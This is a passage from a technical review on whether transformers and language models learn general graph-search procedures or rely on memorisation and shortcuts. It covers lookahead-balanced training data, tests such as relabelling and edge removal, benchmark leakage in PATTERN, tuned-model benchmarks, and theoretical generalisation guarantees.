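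Removing the later nodes from the answer removes the cheat completely, but it also removes the training signal those nodes provide. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked only for the first node and trained each model on a single arm length. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task with three nodes per arm but not with four. The much larger Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five nodes per arm after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven. When the small transformer failed on longer arms, it first learned to name any neighbour of the centre and then memorised the training graphs.

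The models had more difficulty learning the search than carrying it out. Models trained on graphs with arms of up to five nodes could handle arms of up to eight on unseen graphs, but models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing. When the models wrote out the backward search before answering, they learned to handle 20 steps in 20 training updates.

### Random graphs rarely need a deep search

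Path-stars of one size give a network no easy searches to start from. Ordinary random graphs have the opposite problem, because almost all their searches are easy. Saparov and colleagues measure the difficulty by the lookahead:

L = min(length of the path to the goal, length of the longest wrong branch)

A search can stop when it reaches the goal or when every wrong branch has ended. In the five-arm example, L is 3.

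Their "naive" generator arranges up to 41 nodes in a row and gives each new node one to four parents from the earlier nodes, most often one. It then picks a start and a goal at random. Most resulting examples have a lookahead of 1 or 2. The frequency falls exponentially as lookahead increases, and values above 6 almost never occur.

The "balanced" generator begins with the lookahead, which it draws uniformly, and builds a graph to match:

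1. It makes a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. It attaches one or more wrong branches of L or L + 1 edges to the start.
3. It can add a chain that leads into the start, so that the start is not always the only node without a parent.
4. It adds nodes with up to three parents and three children each, without creating loops, so that the number of neighbours is a less useful cue.
5. It shuffles the names.

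Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples from each source. The network only had to name the next node on a path to the goal. A third source consisted of path-stars with varying numbers and lengths of arms. The table shows accuracy on new graphs:

| Trained on | Naive test | Star test | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
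| Naive | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Stars | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 49% |

The last five columns use balanced test graphs. The network trained on naive graphs scored 99% on new naive graphs but failed on balanced graphs with a lookahead of 5. Its score of 49% at a lookahead of 20 is no better than guessing, because a graph with 41 nodes can have only two branches of that length.

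The star-trained network solved the task on which ordinary training had failed in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. It was trained on arms of different lengths, had to output only the first node, and could attend to the edge list in both directions. But it scored only 65% on naive graphs, possibly because nodes in a star never have more than one parent, so it did not have to choose between parents in training when working backwards.

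### The search inside the network

To find out how the networks search, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and input tokens, measured the effects, and traced which information reached the output. They found that the networks merge reachable sets, as described earlier. Suppose the vector for node 8 includes 13, the vector for 13 includes 7, and the vector for 7 includes 4. One layer can add 7 to the set for node 8 and 4 to the set for node 13. The set for 13 now contains the goal, node 4, so 13 is the right first step from node 8. The network can also work backwards, storing for each node the nodes that can reach it.

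The researchers identified this procedure in 92% to 99% of the examples they analysed for the balanced network, depending on the lookahead, and in at most 5% for an untrained network. But for the naive network, they identified it in 88% of the examples with a lookahead of 5, even though that network answered only 26% of such questions correctly. Finding the procedure inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network carries it out correctly.

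The networks did not always merge the largest sets available. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, 65% to 80% of merges were as large as possible. Its six layers were more than the training examples required, so it could solve them without using each layer fully. Saparov and colleagues attribute its failure on deeper searches to this. Ye and colleagues' networks had a similar problem when the training graphs were too small to require the networks' full reach.

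### Larger graphs and larger models

Saparov and colleagues then varied the maximum size of the graphs, training eight-layer networks on 236 million examples per run. The share of 14 runs that learned the balanced training data fell towards zero as the maximum approached 50 nodes. At 31 nodes, they compared networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. The larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but network size had no clear relation to how much training was needed to get past it.

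Writing out the search steps helped only partly. When the network received a partial depth-first trace and had to name the next node, three layers were enough for every graph size tested, up to 47 nodes, but the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation. Another version of the task split each step in two, first choosing a visited node with an unvisited child and then naming the child, but larger models did not make this easier to learn either.

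From these results, Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not solve the search task with standard training, though they allowed that much larger models or a curriculum might change this. Their scaling runs measure how often training succeeds within a fixed training budget. The six-layer network in the table handled 41-node graphs after 883 million examples, with larger batches, so the scaling runs do not show that transformers cannot learn to search graphs of this size. The runs also stop at 60 million parameters, which is a narrow basis for a forecast about models thousands of times larger.

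Later work supports the conclusion most clearly for training at a single difficulty. Xu and colleagues gained only two steps when they moved from their small transformer to GPT-4o. They describe Saparov and colleagues' balanced data as an implicit curriculum, because its easy examples let the network build up to harder ones. Frydenlund explains the data's success in much the same way.

Huang, Nickell and colleagues have since used an explicit curriculum to train models to much longer lookaheads, reaching 256, and larger Pythia models had higher estimated ceilings. Their models were pretrained and saw the difficulties in order, whereas Saparov and colleagues' networks started from random weights and saw all difficulties mixed together. Larger models also needed fewer examples in Trainin and colleagues' experiments. Size can therefore help under some kinds of training, even if it did not help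 in Saparov and colleagues' setup.

The proofs by Ma and Sojoudi and in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* are also reasons for optimism about other kinds of training, although both fix part of the network's design in advance.

The benefit of a larger model can also depend on the graph. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), wider networks approached 100% test accuracy on grids of 100 nodes but did not improve on disconnected chains. The wider networks seem to do better on grids by arranging the nodes on a simple map rather than by using a general search procedure.

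Language models trained to reason in writing can search much deeper than their predecessors. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, first tested them on the hard connectivity problems in the benchmark NLGraph. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99%, DeepSeek's R1 96% and GPT-4o 75%. But NLGraph uses random graphs, and these problems have an average lookahead of at most about 1.8.

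They therefore generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800. The accuracy of the reasoning models dropped sharply at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, or at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, the larger model o3 solved 10% of the two-branch problems and none with more branches. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, so running out of tokens does not explain the drop. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact lookaheads at which they failed are weak evidence about current systems.

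Rameshkumar and colleagues also read 20 of R1's reasoning traces in which it wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked an edge it needed. A model that finds the right edge 99.5% of the time would complete 100 lookups in a row without a mistake about 61% of the time, and 300 about 22% of the time. Accuracy also fell on long chains without branches, where the model only has to follow one edge after another. When the prompt listed the edges of such a chain in order, all the models were almost perfect.

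## Tests that tell a rule from a memory

The order of the edges in a prompt does not affect the right answer, but it determined success or failure on those long chains. Experimenters can change a graph question in many other ways, and each change can reveal a different fault.

### Nine ways to change the question

| Change | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New labelling | Stored edges and routes; cues tied to particular names | Cues that depend only on shape, such as degree counts or a memorised layout |
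| New shape, same size | Memorised layouts; "parent, then root" | Cues that hold for every shape the generator makes |
| New graph family | Statistics of the training generator, such as high degree as a sign of connection | Cues that both families share; weak search, if both need only shallow searches |
| More nodes, same path lengths | Layouts of one fixed size; attention dilution; untrained names or positions | Limited search depth |
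| Longer paths, same number of nodes | Limited search depth; errors that build up; answers of a habitual length | Faults that depend on the size of the graph |
| More branching, same path lengths | Following edges forwards and guessing at forks | Faults that appear only on long paths |
| Changed edge order | Reliance on where an edge stands in the list | Stored edges, degree counts and memorised layouts |
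| One edge removed | Remembered edges; degree counts, if the edge was the only link | Limits on size and path length |
| New wording | Phrases and formats learned in tuning | Faults in the search itself |

Relabelling the nodes is the cleanest of these tests. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, point out that it leaves the work unchanged, because a correct procedure takes the same steps whatever the names are. Reordering the edges can make the task harder, because a sorted list keeps each node's edges together, while a shuffled one makes the model search the whole list for them. A drop in performance after shuffling may therefore mean only that the task got harder. To separate the two effects, Herbst and colleagues sort the edges again after each relabelling.

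Removing an edge is a useful test because it can change the correct answer while leaving the graph almost identical. If the edge was the only link between two parts of the graph, the answer to whether a node in one part connects to a node in the other changes from yes to no, but only two nodes lose a neighbour. A network that counts degrees will give nearly the same output as before. A complete test also removes edges that are not on the route between the two nodes, where the answer should stay the same.

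Larger graphs usually have longer paths, so an experimenter has to separate the effects of graph size and path length. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) lengthens the path in mazes of 30 nodes, and separately adds nodes while keeping the path length fixed. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) places training maps of up to 6×6 squares at random inside 10×10 maps, so that every map has the same size and only the distance from start to goal varies. To test length without branching, Rameshkumar and colleagues used plain chains with depths of up to 1,536.

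### Scoring a path

Depending on the choice of score, a test can miss a model's fault or show one that doesn't exist. Suppose an undirected graph has the edges 1–2, 2–5, 1–3, 3–5, 3–4 and 4–5, and the task is to write a shortest path from 1 to 5. The answer key gives 1, 2, 5.

| Answer | Share of steps that are real edges | Valid route to the goal | Shortest | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 2/2 | yes | yes | yes |
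| 1, 3, 5 | 2/2 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3/3 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2/2 | no | no | no |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2/3 | no | no | no |

Exact-match scoring rejects the route 1, 3, 5, although it is as good as the answer in the key. Per-edge validity gives full marks to 1, 3, 4, although that route never reaches the goal. A short program can avoid both mistakes by checking directly whether an answer is a valid route and whether a shorter one exists.

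Edge validity can be a misleading test, because a model trained on random walks can learn the map without learning to find shortest paths. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, asked such a model for shortest paths on a grid. All its answers were valid paths, but none was a shortest path, and on average they were roughly 14 times as long as necessary. After fine-tuning on shortest paths, 97% of its answers were shortest paths.

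Per-edge scores still help find the cause of a failure. If whole-path accuracy falls only as fast as single-step accuracy predicts as paths grow, the network is no worse at single steps on long paths than on short ones. A steeper fall means something else goes wrong on longer paths.

### When parts of the test graphs recur in training

A test set can consist entirely of new graphs and still contain parts that the network saw in training. PATTERN is a widely used benchmark for graph neural networks, which read a graph directly instead of as text. Each example hides a small random graph, the pattern, inside a larger host graph, and the network has to identify which nodes belong to the pattern. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory*, found that the benchmark contains only 100 patterns. Each appears in 100 training graphs, 20 validation graphs and 20 test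 graphs. The host and its links to the pattern are new every time, but the pattern's edges and node features stay the same.

To find out how much this matters, they wrote a lookup program that copies the 100 patterns from the training labels and searches each test graph for them. They also retrained five published networks and tested them on graphs with newly drawn patterns. The score averages the accuracy on pattern nodes and the accuracy on host nodes, so a method that labels every node a host node scores 50%.

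| Method | Official test | New patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the 100 patterns | 96.6 | 50.6 |
| PPGT | 90.7 | 82.4 |
| GRASS | 90.4 | 81.9 |
| CKGConv | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| GRIT | 87.2 | 85.7 |
| GatedGCN-PE | 86.7 | 86.2 |
| Logistic regression on node statistics | 86.6 | 86.3 |

The lookup beats every published result on the official test but is useless on new patterns. On new patterns, the two networks that scored highest on the official test score lowest, and a linear model that uses only statistics of each node's neighbourhood beats all five networks.

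Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi added controls to check whether the new patterns were just harder. On freshly generated graphs with the old patterns, every method scored about as well as on the official test. When the new patterns matched the old ones in size, PPGT and GRASS still lost 8.1 points each. The researchers then trained CKGConv with a different pattern in every training and validation graph. It gained about two points on new patterns and lost its advantage on the official test. When they trained it on graphs that reused 100 other patterns, it did well on those patterns and poorly on the official ones, so reuse alone is enough to make this network depend on memory.

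PATTERN's original description defines the task as finding a fixed pattern in new graphs, and the official split tests that. That split cannot show whether a network recognises patterns it has never seen. Testing on new patterns would expose memorisation, but a good score still would not establish that the network had learned a rule, because it could be using a shortcut. Pattern nodes tend to have more neighbours than host nodes, and a node's degree and the size of its graph are enough to score 85.2% on the official test.

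The networks in this audit label nodes, but path-finding data can leak in the same way. Dai and colleagues drew all their prompts from one parent graph, so new prompts repeated edges from earlier ones. Relabelling hides this overlap without removing it, because a small component or branch can recur under new names. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend listing everything that a generator draws once and reuses, then scoring the same trained network on familiar and fresh versions of each item. If the network must handle unseen patterns, the validation set should also contain fresh material, because researchers use that set to decide when to stop training.

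### New maps and longer paths

Tong and colleagues tested transfer to new maps separately from transfer to longer paths. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on ten million random walks through several grid maps with blocked edges. This taught the networks which nodes are neighbours on both the training map and the test maps. They then fine-tuned the networks on shortest paths of up to 20 steps, using only the training map, a 50×40 grid of nodes. Given a start node and an end node, the network answered with a series of compass directions.

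The weights therefore store all the maps, and an "unseen" map is one on which the network has not been trained to find shortest paths. Passing this test requires a way of finding short routes that works with any stored map. Passing does not show that the network could use a new map given in a prompt.

The networks found a shortest path more than 90% of the time on three test maps that shared no nodes with the training map and differed in size and density, provided the path was no longer than those in training. On longer paths, accuracy fell sharply, even on the training map.

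One possible reason is that a longer path gives the model more chances to make a mistake. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two parts, each within the training range of lengths, and asked the model for each part separately.

| | Paths of 21–30 steps | Paths of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
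| Whole path correct, given that both parts are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The parts get only slightly harder, and most of the decline comes from paths that the network fails to solve even though it can solve both parts. If the figure in the last row had stayed at 81.1%, the network would still have solved about 71% of the longest paths. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the network cannot reliably keep applying what it has learned as the sequence gets longer.

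The table is stronger evidence for the description of the failure than for its proposed cause. Splitting a path also gives the network a point on the correct route, which it would otherwise have to find. The network could therefore be failing to choose a direction when the goal is far away, rather than failing to repeat a step many times. Consistent with this, a small classifier could predict the remaining distance to the goal from the network's middle layers with up to 86% accuracy, on a map absent from the fine-tuning data. If the network uses this distance to choose a direction, fine-tuning on paths of up to 20 steps gives it no practice with longer distances.

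Training data made a large difference to both kinds of transfer. With a small, fixed number of examples, accuracy on new maps was 94% when every example was a different question, and 82% when each question came with 32 alternative answers. Coverage of the training map also mattered. Accuracy levelled off at around 90% once about 64% of the nodes appeared in some question, provided that each start node had at least four different goals. More goals per node could not make up for poor coverage. Similarly, on one category of mathematical word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 70% to 82% when trained on about 1,000 problems covering many different sets of operations, but only to 72% when trained on fewer problems with ten solutions each.

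To handle longer paths, the networks needed training examples slightly longer than the target. Adding paths of 32 or 34 steps, as about 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on 30-step paths to nearly 90%. Paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little even at 12% of the data, and paths of 80 steps made performance worse. Adding slightly longer paths fixes the failure at a chosen length, but the test no longer measures length generalisation once training includes paths longer than those tested.

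Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a shortest path and 0 for anything else, never beat the best fine-tuned network on new maps or longer paths. It did make training more stable, whereas fine-tuning began to overfit after repeated passes through the data. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that rewarding a network on short chains can produce a rule that works on long ones, but in their theory the network chooses each step using only the current node and its edges. The theory does not guarantee the same result for a network that has to judge which way a distant goal lies.

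Tong and colleagues used extra computation at test time, sampling ten answers and keeping either the most common or the shortest. This raised accuracy at every path length, but accuracy still declined as paths grew. Even with the shortest of ten answers, the networks trained by reinforcement learning only matched a fine-tuned network that gave a single answer.

None of these networks wrote intermediate steps. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of grids of up to 10×10 squares and tested it on grids of up to 20×20. Each grid had exactly one valid path. The model failed on larger grids when it wrote only the path or first traced the path backwards. It did much better when it wrote out a whole search tree, including dead ends, and then retraced the route. On a measure of difficulty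 that reached 15 in training, it still solved more than 40% of the grids at level 25. Its performance declined steadily as difficulty rose, so writing out the search extended the model's range without making it reliable on grids of every size.

### Chains learned in fragments

A long path can also be new because its parts never appear together in training. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, study this with chains of letters. Each letter has a number, and each link adds or subtracts a fixed amount. For example, if B is always A + 1 and C is always B + 2, then setting A to 100 gives the chain A = 100, B = 101, C = 103. In training, the model sees only fragments, such as A and B, mixed with unrelated letters that have random values. At test time, it must produce the complete chain.

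Without worked examples in the prompt, small transformers almost never wrote the letters in the right order. But when Yin and Wang supplied the correct earlier steps, the transformers computed the next value almost perfectly. They had learned the links but not which letter to write next. One or more worked examples of the full chain fixed this, although the full order never appeared in training.

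Success also depended on the length of the fragments relative to the full chain. The networks rarely completed a chain when this ratio was below about 0.3, but the best accuracies approached 100% from 0.3 upwards, such as with three-letter fragments for a ten-letter chain. Larger GPT-2-type models showed the same pattern. Yin and Wang explain that longer fragments make the training sequences more similar to the test prompts. There is therefore little reason to expect the same threshold with other data formats.

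The networks combine two abilities that earlier sections treated separately. They copy the order of the letters from the prompt, a rule that works for any order, and they take the amount for each link from their weights. Yin and Wang prove that two layers are enough to do both, and results from trained networks were consistent with the proof. In a test with chains of five letters and fragments of up to three, a network with two layers and two heads per layer completed every chain. Accuracy was 77% with two layers and one head per layer, 78% with one layer and two heads, and 2% with one layer and one head.

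This is composition of separately learned facts, but it involves no search, because the worked example shows the route. In the ALPINE experiments, the network had to find the fragments that led to the goal itself, and it failed. Scoring only the final letter order or only the individual values would have hidden this difference.

### Language models tuned on graph problems

Pretraining gives language models knowledge of graphs and algorithms, so a tuned model may succeed on these tests because of pretraining or fail because of tuning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the NLGift benchmark in *Can LLM Graph Reasoning Generalize beyond Pattern Memorization?* to measure what tuning adds. They tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-7B on one kind of problem and tested them on others, using connectivity, shortest paths, topological sorting (putting nodes in an order that respects the edges)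 and maximum flow. An answer counted as correct only if both the reasoning path and the result matched the reference.

NLGift covers five kinds of shift:

- wording, such as numbered nodes or friendships between named people
- the numbers attached to edges
- structure, including graph size and the random generator
- a different graph task
- real-world questions that involve a hidden graph, such as putting everyday actions in order

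The benchmark applies two standards. Under the weaker one, tuning has to produce a statistically significant improvement on the new problems. The stronger one asks how much of the possible improvement the model recovers:

recovered share = (tuned on another kind − untuned) / (tuned on the tested kind − untuned)

GPT-3.5 solved 33% of shortest-path problems on large graphs without tuning, 49% after tuning on small graphs and 65% after tuning on large ones. Tuning on small graphs therefore produced about half the gain of tuning on large ones, short of the required 80%.

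Across changes in wording, numbers and structure, the models met the weaker standard in 75% of cases and the stronger one in 35%. Graph size was the hardest structural change. The models recovered strongly in 2 of 8 cases when it changed, compared with 10 of 16 when the generator or how tightly nodes cluster changed. When the task changed, the models improved significantly in only 8 of 24 cases and never met the stronger standard. On real-world questions, tuning helped significantly in 6% of cases and lowered accuracy in 69%.

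These results come from old, lightly tuned models. Each synthetic experiment used 500 training problems, which may be too few to learn a general method. Later work used newer models and reinforcement learning, with mixed success. In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025), the same group trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on connectivity and shortest paths. Llama solved 23% of the synthetic problems before training, 74% after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after reinforcement learning that also checked the intermediate steps.

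Learning to solve graph problems did not reliably improve reasoning on real-world questions, despite the average gains reported. The paper gives an average improvement of 36.5% for a Llama model after fine-tuning and then this kind of reinforcement learning. That figure averages relative changes over eight tasks, and nearly all of it comes from one block-stacking task, where accuracy rose from 7% to 37%, a relative gain of 400%. Accuracy fell on five of the other tasks, and the plain average dropped from 45% to 41%. With reinforcement learning alone, the plain average changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, depending on the model and the reward.

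A much larger training set may do more. *Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems* (2025) continued the pretraining of three language models on 10.9 billion tokens covering 23 graph tasks. Scores rose by up to 4.9% in mathematics and 21.2% in other reasoning domains, but the models got worse at some simpler tasks, such as translation and summarisation. Better scores outside graph tasks do not show that a model has learned a correct graph procedure.

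Herbst and colleagues tested that more directly by comparing Qwen models with G1, a version trained on graph problems through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. They used 49 tasks and randomly relabelled the nodes of each graph ten times. Relabelling lowered G1's accuracy more than Qwen's. In one task, the model has to match nodes from two groups, and the first group always had the lowest numbers in the original data. G1 had apparently learned this pattern, which relabelling removes.

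On numerical tasks, however, G1's answers varied less than Qwen's when the same graph was relabelled, mainly because G1 was right more often and correct answers agree with each other. Consistency alone is weak evidence of a rule, since even a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent. Tuning also made G1 more sensitive to changes in the graph's format and did not consistently help on 12 tasks of a new kind. Larger models without graph tuning were more robust.

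Varying how graphs are described during training can reduce this problem, especially if the model does not have to run the algorithm itself. In *GRAIN*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to extract the graph from a text and pass it to a program that solves the problem. Each training graph appeared with different node names, both as a plain problem and as a realistic story. A reward compared the extracted edges with the true ones. The model reached 95.8% accuracy on six tasks, compared with 89.1% after fine-tuning with the same tools and 37.1% after fine-tuning to answer in text alone. On kinds of stories and names absent from training, its accuracy dropped by 7.8%, compared with 15.8% after fine-tuning. Because the program does the searching, these results test how well the model reads a graph and cannot show whether it has learned to search one.

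It matters whether a model uses code or reasons in text, because current systems can often write and run code. A model that writes a standard algorithm can solve a large graph without following any edges itself. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the two approaches separately, on graphs of 10 to 10,000 nodes.

Models reasoning in text still struggled with long inputs in early 2026. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that accuracy dropped substantially as inputs grew, and that models often checked their own work without benefit. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), language models solved mazes more reliably from lists of neighbouring squares than from drawn grids. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered to 78% accuracy when the prompt told it to work out the maze's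 structure and reflect on its search, so a single prompt can underestimate what a model can do. Neither result is much evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, and both mix the difficulty of finding a route with that of reading a long input.

### A test plan for a model trained on 20-node graphs

Suppose a transformer learns to write a shortest path between two nodes in a graph, or "none" if no path exists. The prompt lists the graph's edges. The training graphs are undirected and have 20 nodes, and each possible edge is present with probability 0.08, so on average a graph has about 15 edges and a node has about 1.5 neighbours.

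Before training, each graph's names should be drawn at random from a pool of at least 40, so that a 40-node test contains no names unseen in training. The edge list should also start at varying positions in the input, so that training covers the positions that longer prompts use.

The next step is to check whether test structures leaked into training. Graphs this sparse break into several components, and small components recur constantly. For each test question, the experimenter takes the component that contains the start node, marks the start and the goal, and checks whether training contained the same structure under any labelling. The experimenter then scores the model separately on familiar and unfamiliar structures. A lookup program based on the familiar structures shows how well memory alone could score, and a regression on node degrees shows how well degrees alone could predict whether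 a path exists.

The tests use 1,000 questions each. At an accuracy of 90%, this gives a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Test | How to build it | What a correct rule should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | New random graphs, with results grouped by distance | Succeed at every distance |
| New labelling | Rename the nodes ten times, keeping the edges in the same order | Give the same path under the new names |
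| Edge order | Shuffle the list ten times | Give the same path |
| Edge removed from the route | Delete an edge without which no path exists | Switch to "none" |
| Edge removed elsewhere | Delete an edge that is not on the path | Give the same path |
| New shapes | Random trees, rings and 4×5 grids, plus the two-chain and two-clique graphs | Find a shortest path or answer "none" |
| More nodes | 40 nodes with edge probability 0.039, at distances common in training | Match its accuracy on 20 nodes |
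| Longer paths | Chains and thin trees of 20 nodes, at distances up to 19 | Match its accuracy at short distances |
| More branching | Two, four or six arms of three edges from the start, with the goal at the end of one | Choose the right arm every time |

These tests need controls so that each measures only one thing. The relabelling, reordering and edge-removal tests should use questions with only one shortest path, because a correct network may otherwise switch between equally good answers. The 40-node graphs need an edge probability of 0.039, because keeping it at 0.08 would double the number of neighbours per node. Long paths in a 20-node graph require an unusual shape, such as a chain or tree, so the experimenter should also ask about nearby nodes in those same graphs. If the network fails on those questions too, the problem is the shape rather than the distance.

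A language model should also be tested with each graph reworded as a road map or a group of friends. All the tests should be repeated on about five networks trained from different random starting weights, since a single run may do well by chance.

The pattern of failures narrows down the cause. A network that fails after the nodes are relabelled relies on their names. If it passes that test but still writes a path after the only connecting link is removed, it probably relies on node degrees or on how connected graphs usually look. If it fails on 40-node graphs even at short distances, replacing the softmax with a strict maximum can show whether attention dilution is the cause. If it fails only on long paths, comparing whole-path accuracy with the accuracy predicted from single steps can distinguish ordinary single-step errors from a limit on how far the network can search.

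A network that fails only on the longest paths may still have learned a useful rule. Any claim about that rule should state its limits, for example "correct on graphs of up to 40 nodes, at distances of up to nine edges".

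## What can be guaranteed about graphs outside the training set

Accuracy on a limited set of graphs leaves the answers on all other graphs open. Suppose a network learns to say whether two nodes are connected, and its training covers every graph with up to 20 nodes. At least two functions fit all the data:

- "yes" if any path joins the two nodes
- "yes" if a path of at most 19 edges joins them

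No shortest path in a 20-node graph has more than 19 edges, so the functions give the same output on every training graph. On a chain of 21 nodes, their outputs differ for the two end nodes, which are 20 edges apart.

A guarantee has to exclude the wrong functions in some other way. Symmetry can exclude some of them. If a network treats all node names alike, its answer on one labelled graph determines its answer on every relabelling of that graph, but not on the 21-node chain. The architecture can also exclude functions. For example, the tree network of Yang and colleagues can only copy material from its prompt, so it cannot output a stored route. The training method favours some of the remaining functions over others, as weight decay favoured the compact lookup in the grokking experiments.

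The structure of a task may also determine the answer to a case that the training labels leave out. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers on a row of cells that all update by the same rule. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Gray wrote this rule as a table of eight entries and hid the result of one entry wherever it occurred. If the network predicts only one update, either value of the hidden entry fits the data. Guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong value, because changing any one cell flips the result. But over two updates, a wrong value causes errors in later cells that training does check, and a constraint solver could always work out the missing entry.

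Training may not find the function even when the data determine it. Only 8 of 80 transformer runs found it within 50 passes through the data. Of 60 longer runs on patterns that had failed at first, 47 succeeded.

### What the existing theorems cover

Yang and colleagues prove theorems about trees, Ma and Sojoudi about depth-first search, Ye and colleagues about connectivity, and *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* about hidden trees. Each theorem holds under different changes to the graph.

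| Guarantee | What may vary | What is held fixed | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error on a given tree is at most a certain multiple of the training error | Labelling, shape, size and path length | The set of names | Training on every labelling of one shape; fixed value matrices; enough training for the given tree |
| The worst error in depth-first search over all directed graphs on N nodes shrinks towards zero | All the edges, including loops and dead ends | N and the node names | Training on every relabelling of one skeleton; a fixed first layer; very small training steps |
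| Connectivity is correct up to diameter 3^L | Labelling and shape | The number of layers, L | A simplified transformer with the right weights, which training may not find |
| The success rate on hidden trees is at least 1 − ε up to a chosen depth | Labelling, shape and the goal's position | The number of children per inner node, the maximum depth and the set of names | Two training stages; fixed slots for each head; an extremely small ε |

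Of the four guarantees, the one for depth-first search is the strongest with respect to graph shape, because it covers every graph on the chosen N nodes with a single trained network. None of the four proves that a single trained network is correct on graphs of every size.

### Names that never occurred in training

The three search guarantees also require every node name to come from the training vocabulary. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, prove a result for "template tasks" that does not have this restriction. A template is a string with placeholders, where different placeholders stand for different symbols. In the simplest task, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. A network might train on AA, BB, AB and BA, then have to label CC and CD.

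A fully connected network, which has no attention, cannot learn this from any amount of data. Roughly speaking, it treats two inputs as similar if they have the same symbols in the same positions, and CC has nothing in common with either AA or AB. Attention can compare the positions within one input:

| | Position 1 matches position 2 |
|---|---|
| AA and CC | yes |
| AB and CD | no |

This comparison does not depend on which symbols the input contains. Boix-Adserà and colleagues use it to prove that, with high probability, the error on a string with unseen symbols is at most

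C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is roughly the probability that the bound fails, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity ρ is one divided by the highest probability that any given symbol fills a placeholder. If two placeholders draw evenly from 100 names, each name appears in 2% of the examples, so ρ is 50. More examples reduce only the first term. Halving the second requires a pool of names four times as large.

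The theorem has several conditions:

- There are finitely many templates, and no string fits two of them.
- The transformer has one layer and is infinitely wide.
- Only the final layer trains, while all the others keep their random starting weights.
- Every test string fits a template from training.

The last condition matters most for graphs. Each combination of graph shape and edge-list order is a separate template. The seven-node tree with one leaf marked as the goal alone gives 360 templates. The theorem therefore covers new node names on graphs seen in training, but not new shapes.

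It also covers only numerical labels, which suit a yes-or-no question about connectivity, but to write a path, a network has to output the new names. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that an attention-only network has trouble copying even a single unseen symbol. As its embeddings get longer, the early training steps improve its performance on such symbols less and less.

One proposed change adds two trainable numbers, a and b, to each attention head. The number a multiplies an identity matrix added to the query-key weights, so every symbol matches itself more strongly, even if it never occurred in training. b does the same for the value and output weights, which lets the head pass on a symbol unchanged. On template tasks, these additions reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten. They also slightly improved GPT-2's predictions of Wikipedia text, while adding 288 parameters to the model's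 117 million.

The tree network also has to learn a multiple of the identity matrix, αI, one name at a time, and its fixed value matrices already copy names unchanged. If its trained matrix B were equal to αI, the network could follow edges between names it had never seen, provided their embeddings were nearly orthogonal.

### Longer problems

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies generalisation to longer inputs using an idealised learner. For each maximum length n, the learner picks a transformer that is close to the simplest of those that are exactly right on every input up to length n/2. A transformer counts as simpler if it has fewer layers and heads, lower numerical precision, smaller weights and less attention between distant positions.

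They prove that if one fixed procedure, with only limited use of positions, computes the answer at every length, then from some n onwards the transformer this learner picks is right on all inputs up to length n. This works because the simplicity measure leaves only finitely many procedures to choose from, and each wrong one is ruled out when it fails at some length. A 21-node chain, which has 20 edges, would rule out the cutoff of 19 edges in the same way.

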